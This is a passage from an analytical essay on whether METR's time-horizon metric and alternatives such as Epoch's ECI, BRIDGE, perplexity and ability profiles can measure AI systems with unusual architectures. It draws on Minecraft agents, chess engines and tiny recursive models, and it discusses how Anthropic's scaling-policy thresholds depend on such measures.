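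But profiles converge only if each system's weaker ability improves faster than its stronger one. The gap between each system's two horizons has to fall from a factor of 60 to 4, so the weaker ability's horizon must double about four more times than the stronger one's. When METR compared fields in 2025, horizons for operating a computer were far shorter than those for software but doubled at a similar pace, which would keep the ratio between them roughly constant. Convergence may also come too late to help with measurement, since METR's collection already has too few hard tasks to measure the best language models.

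### A safety threshold in human hours

Safety policies make the question more pressing, because a developer may decide what precautions to take based on how long a task a model can complete. Anthropic used such a rule in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which had two thresholds for automating AI research. A model would cross the lower one if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company, and the higher one if it could dramatically accelerate "effective scaling", the combined growth of computing power and algorithmic efficiency.

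To rule out both research thresholds, Anthropic considered it enough to show that a model had not reached an earlier checkpoint, the ability to perform "a wide range of 2-8 hour software engineering tasks" autonomously. By the time a model reached the checkpoint, Anthropic aimed to have met, or nearly met, a stronger security standard. It would also publish an update and start testing for the thresholds themselves. An earlier version of the policy, with only one research threshold, had already used the same checkpoint.

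The rule makes sense for a language model. Software is among language models' strongest skills, so one that can't complete an afternoon's programming probably can't do a researcher's whole job. The inference can fail for another architecture. N would complete about 5% of two-hour software tasks and less than 2% of eight-hour ones, well below any reasonable reading of the checkpoint. Suppose, though, that N were strong at choosing experiments and interpreting their results instead of at visual tasks. It could then speed up AI research considerably if an ordinary coding agent wrote the programs, but the checkpoint would have ruled this out.

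The opposite error is less serious. L would complete about 65% of two-hour software tasks and 35% of eight-hour ones. That might count as reaching the checkpoint, although L could still be far from replacing a researcher. Anthropic would then have tested more and tightened its security earlier than it needed to.

The checkpoint's definition also doesn't specify a success rate. On two-hour tasks, Q succeeds half the time and P 23% of the time. If the standard is 50%, Q has reached the lower end of the range and P has not. If it is 80%, both fall well short, and P's horizon is longer.

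The checkpoint no longer applies. Anthropic (2026) describes version 3.0 of the policy, from February 2026, as a comprehensive rewrite, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, has no threshold in human hours. A model now crosses the AI research threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times their cost. The company also considers the threshold crossed if the pace of AI progress doubles and automating research is plausibly a substantial cause.

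The new conditions still partly compare AI with people, but they concern what a system accomplishes instead of how long a task it can do. A system that could do the whole research staff's work would cross the threshold, whatever its architecture or profile. It is hard to tell when a system can do this, and Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6, whose time horizon METR put at about 12 hours, had not crossed the earlier threshold for replacing an entry-level researcher. But the company said that ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective judgments than it would like. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, most of Anthropic's tests of autonomy were saturated, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

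METR has used time horizons in safety assessments without assuming that they are neutral. It estimated the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 162 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350, and called the model a low-risk improvement on its predecessors, on the condition that there were "no risk-critical changes to affordances, architectures or training incentives". The horizon counted as evidence because the model closely resembled ones that METR had already assessed.

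An outside evaluator may find it hard to confirm such a condition. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement and received sensitive information from OpenAI, whose communications and legal staff had to approve the published account. METR could not have made the same argument about a model with a new architecture, even with full access.

### Checks on a new kind of system

An evaluator can start by calculating a separate horizon for each kind of work. This would distinguish L, with horizons of 240 and 4 minutes, from N, with horizons of 4 and 240. But the separate horizons are less precise than the overall one. If the overall horizon is uncertain by a factor of two in each direction, dividing the collection into four equal parts makes each part's horizon uncertain by a factor of about four. An evaluator could still detect a sixtyfold gap with that much uncertainty, but not a twofold one.

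Separate horizons help only if the evaluator divides the tasks in the right way. A new system might be equally good at software and visual tasks but unusually bad at tasks that depend on remembering an earlier step, so the evaluator should also check how well the usual curve fits. Suppose a system with an overall horizon of 31 minutes attempts 20 tasks of that length, ten of each kind. If the system had an independent 50% chance of passing each task, regardless of kind, it would pass at least eight of one kind and at most two of the other only about 0.6% of the time. Such a result would be strong evidence of an uneven profile, and L would often produce it.

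A shallow slope can also reveal an uneven profile. As tasks lengthen from four minutes to four hours, L's average success rate on the evenly mixed collection falls only from 74% to 26%, whereas a system with the same horizon and a slope of 0.6 on all tasks would fall from 85% to 15%. L's 80% horizon on this collection is just over two minutes, about 13 times shorter than its 50% horizon. With a slope of 0.6, it would be five times shorter. But N has exactly the same average curve, so the slope doesn't show where a system's strengths are.

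A full test for DIF needs results from many systems of each kind. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* compares OpenAI's 21 models with Anthropic's 11 because no other named developer had enough models for a stable comparison of individual items. A new architecture will start with one system, so at first evaluators will have to rely on that system's pattern of successes and failures.

The diagnostic plots that Nguyen and Fithian propose don't fill this gap. Their checklist for a valid horizon includes whether one number per task and one per system describe the results well enough, or whether more numbers would do significantly better. They assume that one number each is enough and test other items. Once several systems of the new kind exist, an evaluator could test that assumption by giving each task a separate difficulty for each architecture and checking whether this improves predictions for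 systems left out of the fit.

Evaluators can also recalculate the horizon with different weights for each kind of work and publish the results. They should compare systems under the same weights, because the ranges alone can mislead. As the share of software rises from 20% to 80%, L's horizon rises from 7 to 140 minutes and M's from 14 to 280. The ranges overlap, but M's horizon is twice as long as L's on every mix. The order of L and N depends on the mix, so no single ranking will suit everyone. Reweighting can't make up for missing tasks. If a collection contains only software, evaluators can't discover L's four-minute horizon on visual work by changing the weights.

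## Systems other than language models on human scales

Systems L and N are invented, but real systems other than language models exist, and researchers have timed people on some of the same tasks. METR's chart can't show whether equal readings mean equal capability for these systems, because METR measures only language models. Its update log lists only language models, from DeepSeek-R1 in March 2025 to Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, and the older part of the series goes back to GPT-2.

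GPT-2 only learned to predict text, while DeepSeek-R1 and o3 also learned to reason at length before answering, through reinforcement learning. The trend continued through this change in training, which is some evidence that human time works as a scale of capability across training methods. But all three models are transformers that first learned from human text, and language models tend to succeed on the same tasks.

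The test also excludes systems that can't read written instructions and operate a computer through a harness within a limit on the amount of text they process. The chart has no points for the excluded systems, so a smooth line through the points it does have is weak evidence about them.

### When the formula gives no horizon

METR's curve has a finite 50% horizon only if the agent completes some tasks and fails others, and fails more often as tasks get longer. If an agent fails every task, the fit improves as the horizon shrinks, so the best value is zero. If it completes every task, the fit improves as the horizon grows, so there is no best value. In either case the software may still output a number, but it comes from the penalty on extreme values. If an agent completes 70% of tasks at every length, the slope is zero and the curve never reaches 50%.

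| What happens in the test | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| The system can't receive the tasks or act on them | undefined, as there are no attempts |
| It attempts the tasks and fails nearly all | below the shortest task |
| It fails more often as tasks get longer | a number |
| It completes nearly all, however long | above the longest task, perhaps unbounded |
| It does equally well at every length | undefined, as the curve has no crossing |

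On LongVideoBench, a set of questions about videos, METR found that models usually score higher on clips of 15 to 60 seconds than on clips of 8 to 15 seconds. Where length barely affects success, METR thinks a plain percentage score may be more informative than a time horizon, and that a system's speed or its effect on people's productivity may matter more economically.

### Twenty minutes of Minecraft

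In the video game Minecraft, players gather materials in a randomly generated world and craft tools from them. To mine a diamond, a player normally has to make a wooden pickaxe, then a stone one, then an iron one. In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) presented an OpenAI agent that can do this through ordinary mouse and keyboard controls, choosing an action 20 times a second.

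They first paid people to play Minecraft for about 2,000 hours and recorded every key press and mouse movement. One network learned from these recordings to infer a player's actions from video. It then labelled about 70,000 hours of Minecraft videos from the internet, and a second network learned from them to imitate the players. After further training on videos of the early game, the second network practised by reinforcement learning in 1.3 million games of up to ten minutes, or more than 20 years of play in total.

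Baker and colleagues also timed experienced players. The median player took 50 seconds to make a crafting table, 1.2 minutes to make wooden tools and 2.3 minutes to make stone tools. A diamond pickaxe took more than 20 minutes, or about 24,000 actions. The table shows how often the agent and the human players obtained the last items in the chain.

| Item | VPT agent | People |
|---|---|---|
| Iron pickaxe | over 80% | 57% |
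| Diamond | almost 20% | 15% |
| Diamond pickaxe | 2.5% | 12% |

The agent did better than people at getting iron pickaxes and diamonds but much worse at getting diamond pickaxes. Baker and colleagues did not calculate a time horizon, but their data allow a rough estimate. People's median time for an iron pickaxe is between 2.3 and 10 minutes, because it must take longer than the 2.3 minutes for stone tools, and more than half of the players had one within ten minutes. Later papers give a time of about 20 minutes for a diamond. The agent's success rates on these two items, 80% and 20%, are equally far from 50% on METR's curve, so the horizon is the geometric mean of the two times, between 7 and 14 minutes.

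That is at least twice the 3.5-minute horizon METR estimated for the first GPT-4, which came out a year later. The longer horizon doesn't show that the Minecraft agent was more capable in general. It couldn't attempt even METR's one-second questions, because it acts only on what it has seen in the game. GPT-2 could read and answer those questions, though it got many of them wrong. Baker and colleagues state that nobody can ask the Minecraft agent to do a specific task, though it became weakly steerable in an early experiment with written captions.

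The decline in success along the chain is also only weak evidence that human time predicts difficulty for this agent. An agent must find diamonds before it can make a diamond pickaxe, so later items can't have higher success rates than earlier ones, except when an agent finds an item in a chest. METR's tasks are separate, so an agent can complete a long one after failing a short one.

### The same task with easier controls

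DreamerV3, from Google DeepMind, learned to collect diamonds in Minecraft without any human examples. *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025) describes its three networks. A world model predicts what will follow from each possible action, a second network estimates how good the predicted outcomes are, and a third chooses actions. The agent collects experience in the game, then improves by training on the world model's predictions. It found diamonds within 100 million steps in all ten training runs.

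Hafner and colleagues compare this with the 20 minutes that experienced people need, a figure they take from Baker and colleagues, whose players used the ordinary controls. DreamerV3 had simpler controls. It chose from 25 actions, crafted items with a single command instead of dragging them through a menu, and could break blocks within a few steps. In the ordinary game, a player may have to hold down a mouse button for 400 steps to break a block. An untrained agent that picks among 25 actions at random would hold it that long with a probability of about $10^{-560}$, so it would never discover that holding the button breaks the block.

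The changes make sense for studying how an agent explores, but the agent's task is no longer the one on which the human baseline was measured. A person with DreamerV3's controls would presumably need less than 20 minutes, but someone would have to time people using them to find out how much less.

DreamerV3 looks far worse in another comparison. Scientific American (2025) reports that it needs about nine days of continuous play to find at least one diamond, while experts need 20 to 30 minutes. The agent takes roughly 500 times as long, but its time includes learning the game from nothing, while the experts' time excludes the hours they spent learning to play.

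### A rough horizon for a world-model agent

A later version, Dreamer 4, used the ordinary mouse and keyboard again and never practised in the real game. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes how its world model was trained on 2,541 hours of recorded human play. The agent learned to imitate the players, then practised in video generated by the world model. In 1,000 one-hour test games, it made a stone pickaxe in over 90% of games, made an iron pickaxe in 29% and found a diamond in 0.7%.

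We can combine these rates with the human times to estimate a horizon. A success rate of 90% on a 2.3-minute item corresponds to log odds of about 2.2, and a rate of 0.7% on a 20-minute item to about −5.0. The two items are 3.1 doublings apart, so

$$\beta \approx \frac{2.2 + 5.0}{3.1} \approx 2.3, \qquad h \approx 2.3 \times 2^{\,2.2/2.3} \approx 4.5\ \text{minutes}$$

Dreamer 4's slope is about four times as steep as the slope for the language models in METR's first paper. A language model with the same 4.5-minute horizon and a slope of 0.6 would complete about 22% of 20-minute tasks, while Dreamer 4 completes fewer than 1%. Dreamer 4's 80% horizon would be about three minutes, which is two thirds of its 50% horizon rather than the usual one fifth. The invented systems P and Q differed in the same way, but by less.

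This estimate is fragile because it uses only two points, and 0.7% is only about seven diamonds in 1,000 games. The researchers had also divided the long task into shorter ones, using a fixed list of prompts to direct Dreamer 4 from one item to the next during the tests. A chart of horizons by release date would show a decline from the older VPT agent to Dreamer 4, largely because the VPT agent could practise in the real game.

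Hafner and colleagues also trained a language model, Google's Gemma 3, which processes text and images, to imitate the players on the same task. It made an iron pickaxe in 11% of games, compared with Dreamer 4's 29%, although Gemma 3 had learned from far more data beforehand. Within Minecraft, the human scale is a fair way to rank the two, since both had the same controls and goal. But for a task such as summarising a report, Gemma 3 would be the obvious choice, because Dreamer 4 could not receive the request.

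### A chess engine at any thinking time

People have played chess against computers at every pace from a few minutes per game to several days per move, and an engine such as Stockfish now beats even the best players at all of them. In Ngo's terms, there is no known time $t$ at which people do better, so Besiroglu's horizon of decades for chess programs could only be an extrapolation.

Suppose we tried to measure this horizon with 20 problems that each take strong players eight hours, and the engine solved them all. With a slope of 0.6, an engine with a horizon of 66 hours would have only a 5% chance of doing this, so the horizon is probably longer. With a slope of 0.3, the same reasoning gives a lower limit of 540 hours. We couldn't tell from these results which slope is right, because the engine had no failures from which to estimate how quickly success declines.

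METR has a similar problem with its strongest language models, but it can add longer tasks that these models still fail, whereas longer chess problems may never help with engines. An engine may misjudge a position in which the weaker side has built an unbreakable defence, even though a good player can recognise the defence quickly. If the few remaining failures are of this sort, they have little to do with how long people take, and the horizon is undefined even with a perfect set of problems.

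Two engines that beat every human player would both have horizons with no upper limit, even if one wins nearly every game against the other. Programmers therefore compare engines by having them play each other.

A chess engine has no time horizon outside chess. It takes a position and returns a move, so it can't accept a task such as fixing a reported bug. Plotting it at zero or at infinity on METR's chart would be equally wrong.

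### Small networks for grid puzzles

ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 are earlier versions of ARC-AGI-3 that use puzzles instead of games. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. In 2025, very small networks did surprisingly well on these puzzles. According to *Tiny Recursive Reasoning with Mamba-2 Attention Hybrid* (2026), the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) scored 40.3% on ARC-AGI-1 with only 27 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). It beat many commercial language models of the time.

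In *Less is More* (2025), Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau then simplified it into the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM). *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the competition's technical report, gives TRM 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. TRM has 7 million parameters, about 200 times fewer than the largest GPT-2. *Less is More* won the competition's first prize for papers.

TRM keeps a current answer $y$ to the puzzle $x$ and a working memory $z$. A single network $f$ updates them in turn:

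$$z \leftarrow f(x, y, z)\ \text{ repeated } n \text{ times}, \qquad y \leftarrow f(y, z)$$

TRM repeats the whole cycle up to 16 times, which lets it correct mistakes in its earlier answers. HRM used two separate networks where TRM uses one, so the second network probably wasn't what made HRM successful. The network $f$ consists of transformer blocks, as in a language model. TRM is a different kind of system because it uses these blocks differently and never learned language.

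Researchers have continued to investigate where these scores come from. ARC Prize published an analysis, *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, in August 2025. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (December 2025) examines TRM's design and its use of computation at test time. The 2026 follow-ups include a hybrid with Mamba-2, an alternative to the transformer's usual way of relating parts of its input, *Probabilistic Tiny Recursive Model* (2026), and *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (November 2026).

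ARC-AGI scores are percentages, so comparing them with human performance requires a human result. In 2025, METR listed ARC-AGI among the benchmarks for which it would like human times. It warned that the makers of some such puzzles had deliberately chosen problems that are harder for AI than for people. If those makers had language models in mind, the puzzles may underrate language models relative to a system with different weaknesses.

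Even with human times for the puzzles, a time horizon for TRM might make little sense. With METR's usual slope of 0.6, TRM's 45% score on ARC-AGI-1 puts its horizon a third of a doubling below the length of a typical puzzle, and its 8% score on ARC-AGI-2 puts it about four doublings below. The two horizons would match only if ARC-AGI-2 puzzles took people 13 times as long as ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. If people take about the same time on both, TRM's horizon is 13 times as long on ARC-AGI-1 as on ARC-AGI-2, although both sets consist of grid puzzles.

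TRM fails most of ARC-AGI-2, but its score still measures its ability, whereas it can't take METR's test. GPT-2, by contrast, has a two-second horizon on METR's chart but would presumably solve almost no grid puzzles, even if someone wrote them out as text.

### Robots

METR's comparison of nine benchmarks and Tesla's driving software includes no robot arm or household robot. METR listed RLBench, a set of tasks for a simulated robot arm, among possible follow-up experiments to test whether its longer tasks are also harder. Hafner and colleagues trained a version of Dreamer 4's world model on robot videos. People could then steer a robot simulated by the model to pick up objects or turn over a bowl. Because people chose the actions, this tests how well the model predicts the world and doesn't give a time horizon for a robot.

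Human time may be a poor scale for robotic manipulation. Picking up a mug and threading a needle can both take a person a few seconds, but threading the needle requires far more precision. A robot might complete nearly all tasks that need little precision and fail those that need a lot, however long they take a person. A curve of its success rate against human time, fitted to both kinds of task, would then be almost flat.

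### Narrow systems and a new general one

One could reply that these systems are all narrow, while the case for a human scale concerns a new general system. We already know without METR's chart that a chess engine can't write software. A general system could presumably read instructions and operate a computer, so it could take the test, and its time horizon would usually be defined. It might also learn from human text, as language models do, and so have a capability profile similar to theirs.

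This reply deals with systems that can't take the test, but it doesn't guarantee that the horizon will mean the same thing once they can. Suppose a new general system resembles a chess engine on some of METR's tasks, completing them no matter how long they take people. On the rest, it performs like a language model with a one-hour horizon and a slope of 0.6. The table shows the task length at which its average success rate falls to 50%.

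| Share of tasks it always completes | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1 hour |
| 40% | 6.4 hours |
| 45% | 14 hours |
| 49% | 92 hours |
| 50% or more | unbounded |

The system fails half of the remaining one-hour tasks in every row. Between 45% and 50%, a small change in the choice of tasks would move its reading from under two working days to infinity. A language model could also have this profile, but METR's data suggest that current ones mostly don't, because in all the main parts of the collection their success rates fall as tasks get longer.

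We can't infer from the narrow systems how likely such a profile is in a general system. They are narrow partly because their developers trained them on one game or one kind of puzzle, and a system that learns from many kinds of work may have fewer extremes. DreamerV3 comes closest to an intermediate case. Hafner and colleagues used the same algorithm and settings on more than 150 tasks, including Atari games and simulated robots, and it matched or beat specialised methods in most of the fields they tested. But it learned each task from scratch, so the result was many narrow agents. The researchers leave a single world model for many fields to future work.

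A time horizon describes a trained agent, so it is unclear what it would mean for an algorithm that can train a different agent for each task. If a new general system learned on the job as DreamerV3 does, testers would have to decide how long it may practise before an attempt counts. METR's baseliners have about five years of professional experience but haven't seen the task before. DreamerV3 would fail at almost everything without practice, but after nine days of practice it can do a task that takes people 20 minutes.

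## Indices and profiles that do not depend on human time

A chess engine has no meaningful time horizon, and a Minecraft agent's horizon depends on its controls and on how much it has practised. Other measures don't require timing people on new tasks. Some combine scores on many benchmarks into one index, others test how well a model predicts text, and others report each of a system's abilities separately. A new architecture would cause problems for these measures too, though not always the same ones.

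### One scale from many benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI calculates from 41 benchmarks, is a regularly updated version of the scale that Ho and colleagues built from benchmark scores. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that a model counts as more capable if it does well on difficult benchmarks, and a benchmark counts as more difficult if capable models can't score highly on it.

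This works, despite seeming circular, because some models take several of the tests and so connect models that have no test in common. Suppose model A scores 50% on an easy test and model C scores 50% on a hard one. Model B scores 80% on the easy test and 20% on the hard one. If both tests have a slope of 1, B is 1.39 units above the easy test's difficulty and 1.39 units below the hard test's. The hard test is therefore 2.77 units harder, and C is 2.77 units more capable than A.

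Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, according to *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers represent AI capabilities. Epoch AI also rescales scores so that random guessing counts as zero, and uses each model's best score on a benchmark.

Among language models, a single number predicts benchmark scores well. For benchmarks with more than 40 results, Ho and colleagues found that their equation explained 81% of the variation on average. But Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, which tests coding, and several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. Greg Burnham of Epoch AI analysed nearly the same data and found a second pattern, strong coding combined with weak vision and mathematics, which he called "Claudiness".

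The index also continued to work when developers introduced reasoning models in September 2024. Since then, according to Epoch AI, the best reasoning models have gained 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning training. The new models were scored on the same tests as the old ones and had broadly similar strengths, so the change appeared only as faster growth.

### An index for a system with the opposite strengths

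A new system needs scores on enough benchmarks to get an index. Ho and colleagues left out every model with results on three or fewer benchmarks, so a puzzle solver like TRM with scores only on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 would not qualify. If they had included it, the equation would also have predicted its scores on law and biology questions, which it can't read.

A general system could take all the tests and still not fit the scale. Suppose a coding benchmark has a difficulty of 1 and a visual benchmark has a difficulty of 3, both with a slope of 2. A language model with a capability of 2 scores 88% on coding and 12% on vision, while a new system scores 12% on coding and 88% on vision.

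Ho and colleagues choose the capability that minimizes the squared errors in the predicted scores. For the new system, two values fit equally well. A capability of about 0 predicts its coding score correctly but is far off on vision, and a capability of about 4 does the reverse. The value halfway between them fits worse than either because it misses both scores by 76 percentage points.

With more benchmarks, the result depends on which kind of benchmark is more numerous. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that splitting one benchmark into two similar ones doubles its weight. This makes little difference for a language model, because its results on most benchmarks imply about the same capability, but it could move the new system's result by four units. GPT-4 and GPT-5 are about one unit apart.

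The current index might handle this better. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes combining item response theory with Bayesian modelling, which produces a range of plausible values instead of a single best one. Users could at least take a very wide range as a warning that the system doesn't fit the scale.

Anthropic has its own internal index, called AECI, and Kinniment and colleagues describe the modelling behind another, MCI, in an appendix. *FrontierCS 2* (2026), a benchmark for computer science research, adapts Epoch AI's method to use the margin by which an agent's result exceeds or falls short of a human reference solution. The human solution has no index of its own because it is the point of comparison, but every agent's index depends on its quality.

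### Turning index points into hours

Epoch AI calls an ECI value on its own "an abstract number" and publishes curves that convert it into expected benchmark scores. Many people would rather have hours. Ho and colleagues therefore fitted a line to models that had both a capability score $C$ on their original scale and a time horizon from METR:

$$\text{time horizon in minutes} = \exp(3.69\,C - 4.58)$$

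They used about 60% of the models to fit the line and the rest to test it. The line explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizons. For GPT-4, with a capability of 1.60, the formula gives a horizon of just under 4 minutes, and for GPT-5, with 2.65, about three hours. METR's figures on its original tasks were 5.4 minutes and 2 hours 18 minutes.

Naam reports a rule of thumb that the 80% horizon doubled with about every five ECI points among the models METR measured. Ho and colleagues' formula gives nearly the same rule. In their formula, the horizon doubles every $\ln 2/3.69$, or 0.19, units. GPT-5 is 0.84 units above the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.68 above the October version, and the ECI puts GPT-5 20 points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A doubling therefore takes about 4.5 ECI points if the June version is used, or 5.5 if the October version is used. The formula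 is for 50% horizons, but if all models have the same slope, their 80% horizons double at the same rate.

At 14 points a year, the rule implies that horizons double about every four months. Small errors in the index become large errors in hours. Epoch AI's 90% interval for o1-mini is five points wide, which corresponds to a factor of two in its horizon. An error in the rule has a larger effect the further a model is beyond the measured range. A model 30 points beyond that range would have a horizon 64 times as long as one at its upper end if each doubling takes five points, but only 32 times as long if it takes six.

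Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's internal index to estimate that the most powerful available models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. METR considered its own measurements unreliable beyond 16 hours, so its chart couldn't confirm the estimate.

The index's equation has no term for time. The conversion works because language models that score higher on benchmarks in general have also completed longer software tasks. This connection can be loose for single benchmarks. Among the 18 that Ho and colleagues had enough data to test, the typical benchmark explained 62% of the variation in horizons. SWE-bench Verified predicted horizons worse than guessing the average, even though it consists of software problems. Each of these tests used few models, so the figures are rough.

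The conversion would fail for the invented systems L and N, which have opposite strengths in software and visual tasks. An index that drew equally on software and visual benchmarks of matching difficulty would give both systems the same value, and so the same number of hours. But their horizons on software tasks alone differ by a factor of 60, or almost six doublings. By Naam's rule, that is about 30 points, more than the difference between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

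### Human times inferred from model results

Timing people is expensive, so Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, estimate how long tasks take people from how well models do on them. They collected successes and failures on METR's 170 original tasks and on four other benchmarks: SWE-bench Verified, GDPval, the machine-learning competitions of MLE-bench and the hacking challenges of Cybench. They then fitted an equation of the same form as Ho and colleagues', but to individual tasks instead of whole benchmarks, which gave each task $i$ a difficulty $b_i$. Liu and colleagues knew the human times $h_i$ for METR's tasks, so they could fit a straight line between difficulty and the logarithm of time:

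$$\log h_i = \text{slope} \times b_i + \text{intercept}$$

The line explained 81% of the variation, and each extra unit of difficulty corresponded to 2.26 times as much human time. Liu and colleagues used it to infer times for the other benchmarks.

Liu and colleagues' results for Cybench look good. The inferred times explained 45% of the variation in actual times, and 92.3% of them were between half and twice the actual time. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro consistently overestimated the times from the task descriptions. But the researchers left out challenges that no model had solved. Cybench also records how long the first team took to solve each challenge in a competition, while METR measures how long skilled newcomers take working alone, so the two kinds of time could differ even if the method worked perfectly.

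Liu and colleagues infer that GDPval tasks most commonly take people 4 to 15 minutes, but the professionals who supplied the tasks needed about seven hours on average, roughly 30 to 100 times as long. Part of the gap may come from a few very long tasks raising the average, or from lenient grading, since Gemini 3 Pro judged the work without seeing an expert's version. But language models are also good at writing reports and filling in spreadsheets, and the method can't distinguish tasks that are quick for people from tasks that are merely easy for language models.

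Liu and colleagues also calculate that time horizons double about every six months, and they consider this independent validation of METR's trend. It is only partly independent, because METR's human times determine the conversion from difficulty to hours, and the argument for a straight line starts from METR's finding that horizons grow exponentially. The two methods also give different horizons. Liu and colleagues estimate about two hours for the best model, Claude Opus 4.5, while METR measured almost five.

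A new architecture would make the circularity worse. All the systems in the data are language models or agents built on them, so "difficulty" means difficulty for language models. Suppose a task has a difficulty of 1 for them and 3 for a new kind of system, on the same scale. If a difficulty of 1 corresponds to 30 minutes of human time, a difficulty of 3 corresponds to about two and a half hours. As more of the new systems were added to the data, the inferred human time for the task would rise from 30 minutes towards two and a half hours, although people's actual time had not changed.

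Liu and colleagues' method is useful for estimating missing times as long as new models resemble old ones, but it relies on machines' results, and human time was attractive because it did not depend on them.

### How well a model predicts text

Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text it hasn't seen before. The model reads the text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. For a text of $N$ tokens $x_1, \dots, x_N$,

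$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}), \qquad \text{perplexity} = e^{L}$$

The average $L$ is the log-perplexity, also known as the cross-entropy loss. If a model gives every correct token a probability of 50%, $L$ is 0.69 and the perplexity is 2, as if the model were choosing between two equally likely tokens each time. Lower values are better.

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI companies use perplexity to compare their models and inform shared safety standards. According to the newsletter thezvi, he said OpenAI's models began producing groundbreaking mathematical results at a log-perplexity of about 0.76. He expects further transformative capabilities between 0.68 and 0.70, though he doesn't know what they will be. If these figures use natural logarithms, the typical probability of the correct token rises only from 47%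 at 0.76 to 50% at 0.69.

Perplexity has advantages as a safety measure. It needs no human baseline, and a developer can calculate it before teaching a model to follow instructions. An employee of METR, writing in a personal capacity, considered it a much better basis for limits than computing power alone, because as their methods improve, developers can achieve more with the same computing power.

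But perplexity describes only the base model, before the later training that teaches it to reason and act. thezvi points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have nearly the same perplexity on OpenAI's chart, although they are almost three years apart. On METR's chart, the horizon rose roughly a hundredfold between the two models, from under 4 minutes to about 6 hours. OpenAI's chart may not fully correct for a change in how its models divide text into tokens, and Ord suspects that the chart's shape is partly an artefact of measurement. Still, most of the progress in those years evidently came from something perplexity doesn't measure.

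The division into tokens also makes companies' figures hard to compare. Suppose two models assign the same probability, $e^{-80}$, to a passage of 400 bytes, but one divides it into 100 tokens and the other into 80. Their log-perplexities are 0.8 and 1.0, although they predict the passage equally well. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, suggests that companies may need to report bits per byte instead:

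$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{N L}{B \ln 2}$$

where $B$ is the number of bytes. Both models get 0.29. Suleyman could report a directly comparable log-perplexity of 0.819 for Microsoft's MAI-2 Base, about the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's base model, only because it uses OpenAI's tokens and OpenAI let Microsoft use its test text.

Even bits per byte can be measured only for systems that assign probabilities to text, which chess engines and DreamerV3 don't do. DreamerV3's world model predicts what will happen in a game, but its prediction error can't be converted into an error in predicting text. Researchers can often calculate only an upper limit on perplexity for experimental text generators that refine a whole passage at once instead of predicting one token after another.

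A system can also gain abilities without predicting text better. GPT-6 Astra did far better on ARC-AGI-3 when the harness preserved its reasoning, but its base model had the same perplexity either way. If a new architecture's strength came from memory or planning outside a language model, a limit on perplexity would not restrict it.

### Profiles instead of a single number

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation*, rate what each question demands instead of how long it takes. They wrote 18 rubrics for demands such as attention, reasoning and knowledge of particular subjects, and had a language model use them to rate questions from 63 tasks. For each demand, they found the level at which a system's success rate falls to 50%. That level is like a time horizon, but measured in demand instead of human minutes.

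The grades depend on the questions and not on which systems can answer them, so a new architecture would not change them. The profiles would also show how L and N differ, since their strengths are on opposite scales. But Zhou and colleagues tested only 15 language models, and the scales would still miss a new system's main weakness if none of the 18 demands captured it. The method also still relies on a human reference, because the rubrics describe demands in terms of human thinking and knowledge.

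Hendrycks, Song and colleagues define artificial general intelligence by ten abilities, with people as the explicit standard. Full marks require the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. GPT-4 scored 27 in total and GPT-5 scored 57. Between the two models, the score rose from 0 to 7 out of ten in reasoning and from 4 to 10 in mathematics, but stayed at 0 for storing new memories.

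A system with ten points in each of five abilities and none in the other five would total 50, the same as a system with five points in each of the ten. Weighting the abilities equally is also a choice. An ability that people don't have, such as predicting the next thousand frames of a video in detail, would earn no points.

In March 2026 Google DeepMind proposed a similar framework in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*. It divides cognition into ten faculties, including perception, memory and social cognition, and ranks a system in each against a broad sample of adults. The resulting profile would show where a new system is weaker than most adults but, like any set of percentiles, couldn't distinguish between systems that outperform everyone in the sample.

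| Measure | Unit | Are people needed? | Can it score a non-language system? | Effect of a sharply different profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's time horizon | Human working time | Yes, to time the tasks | Only if it can follow the instructions and use a computer | The result depends on the mix of tasks and may be undefined |
| ECI | Points, with GPT-5 at 150 | Only to make the benchmarks | Only if it can take enough of the benchmarks | The more numerous kind of benchmark can decide the result |
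| BRIDGE | Inferred human time | Yes, to calibrate the scale | Only if it can attempt the tasks | The inferred human times change |
| Perplexity | Average log-probability per token | Mainly as authors of the text | No, unless it assigns probabilities to text | Not visible |
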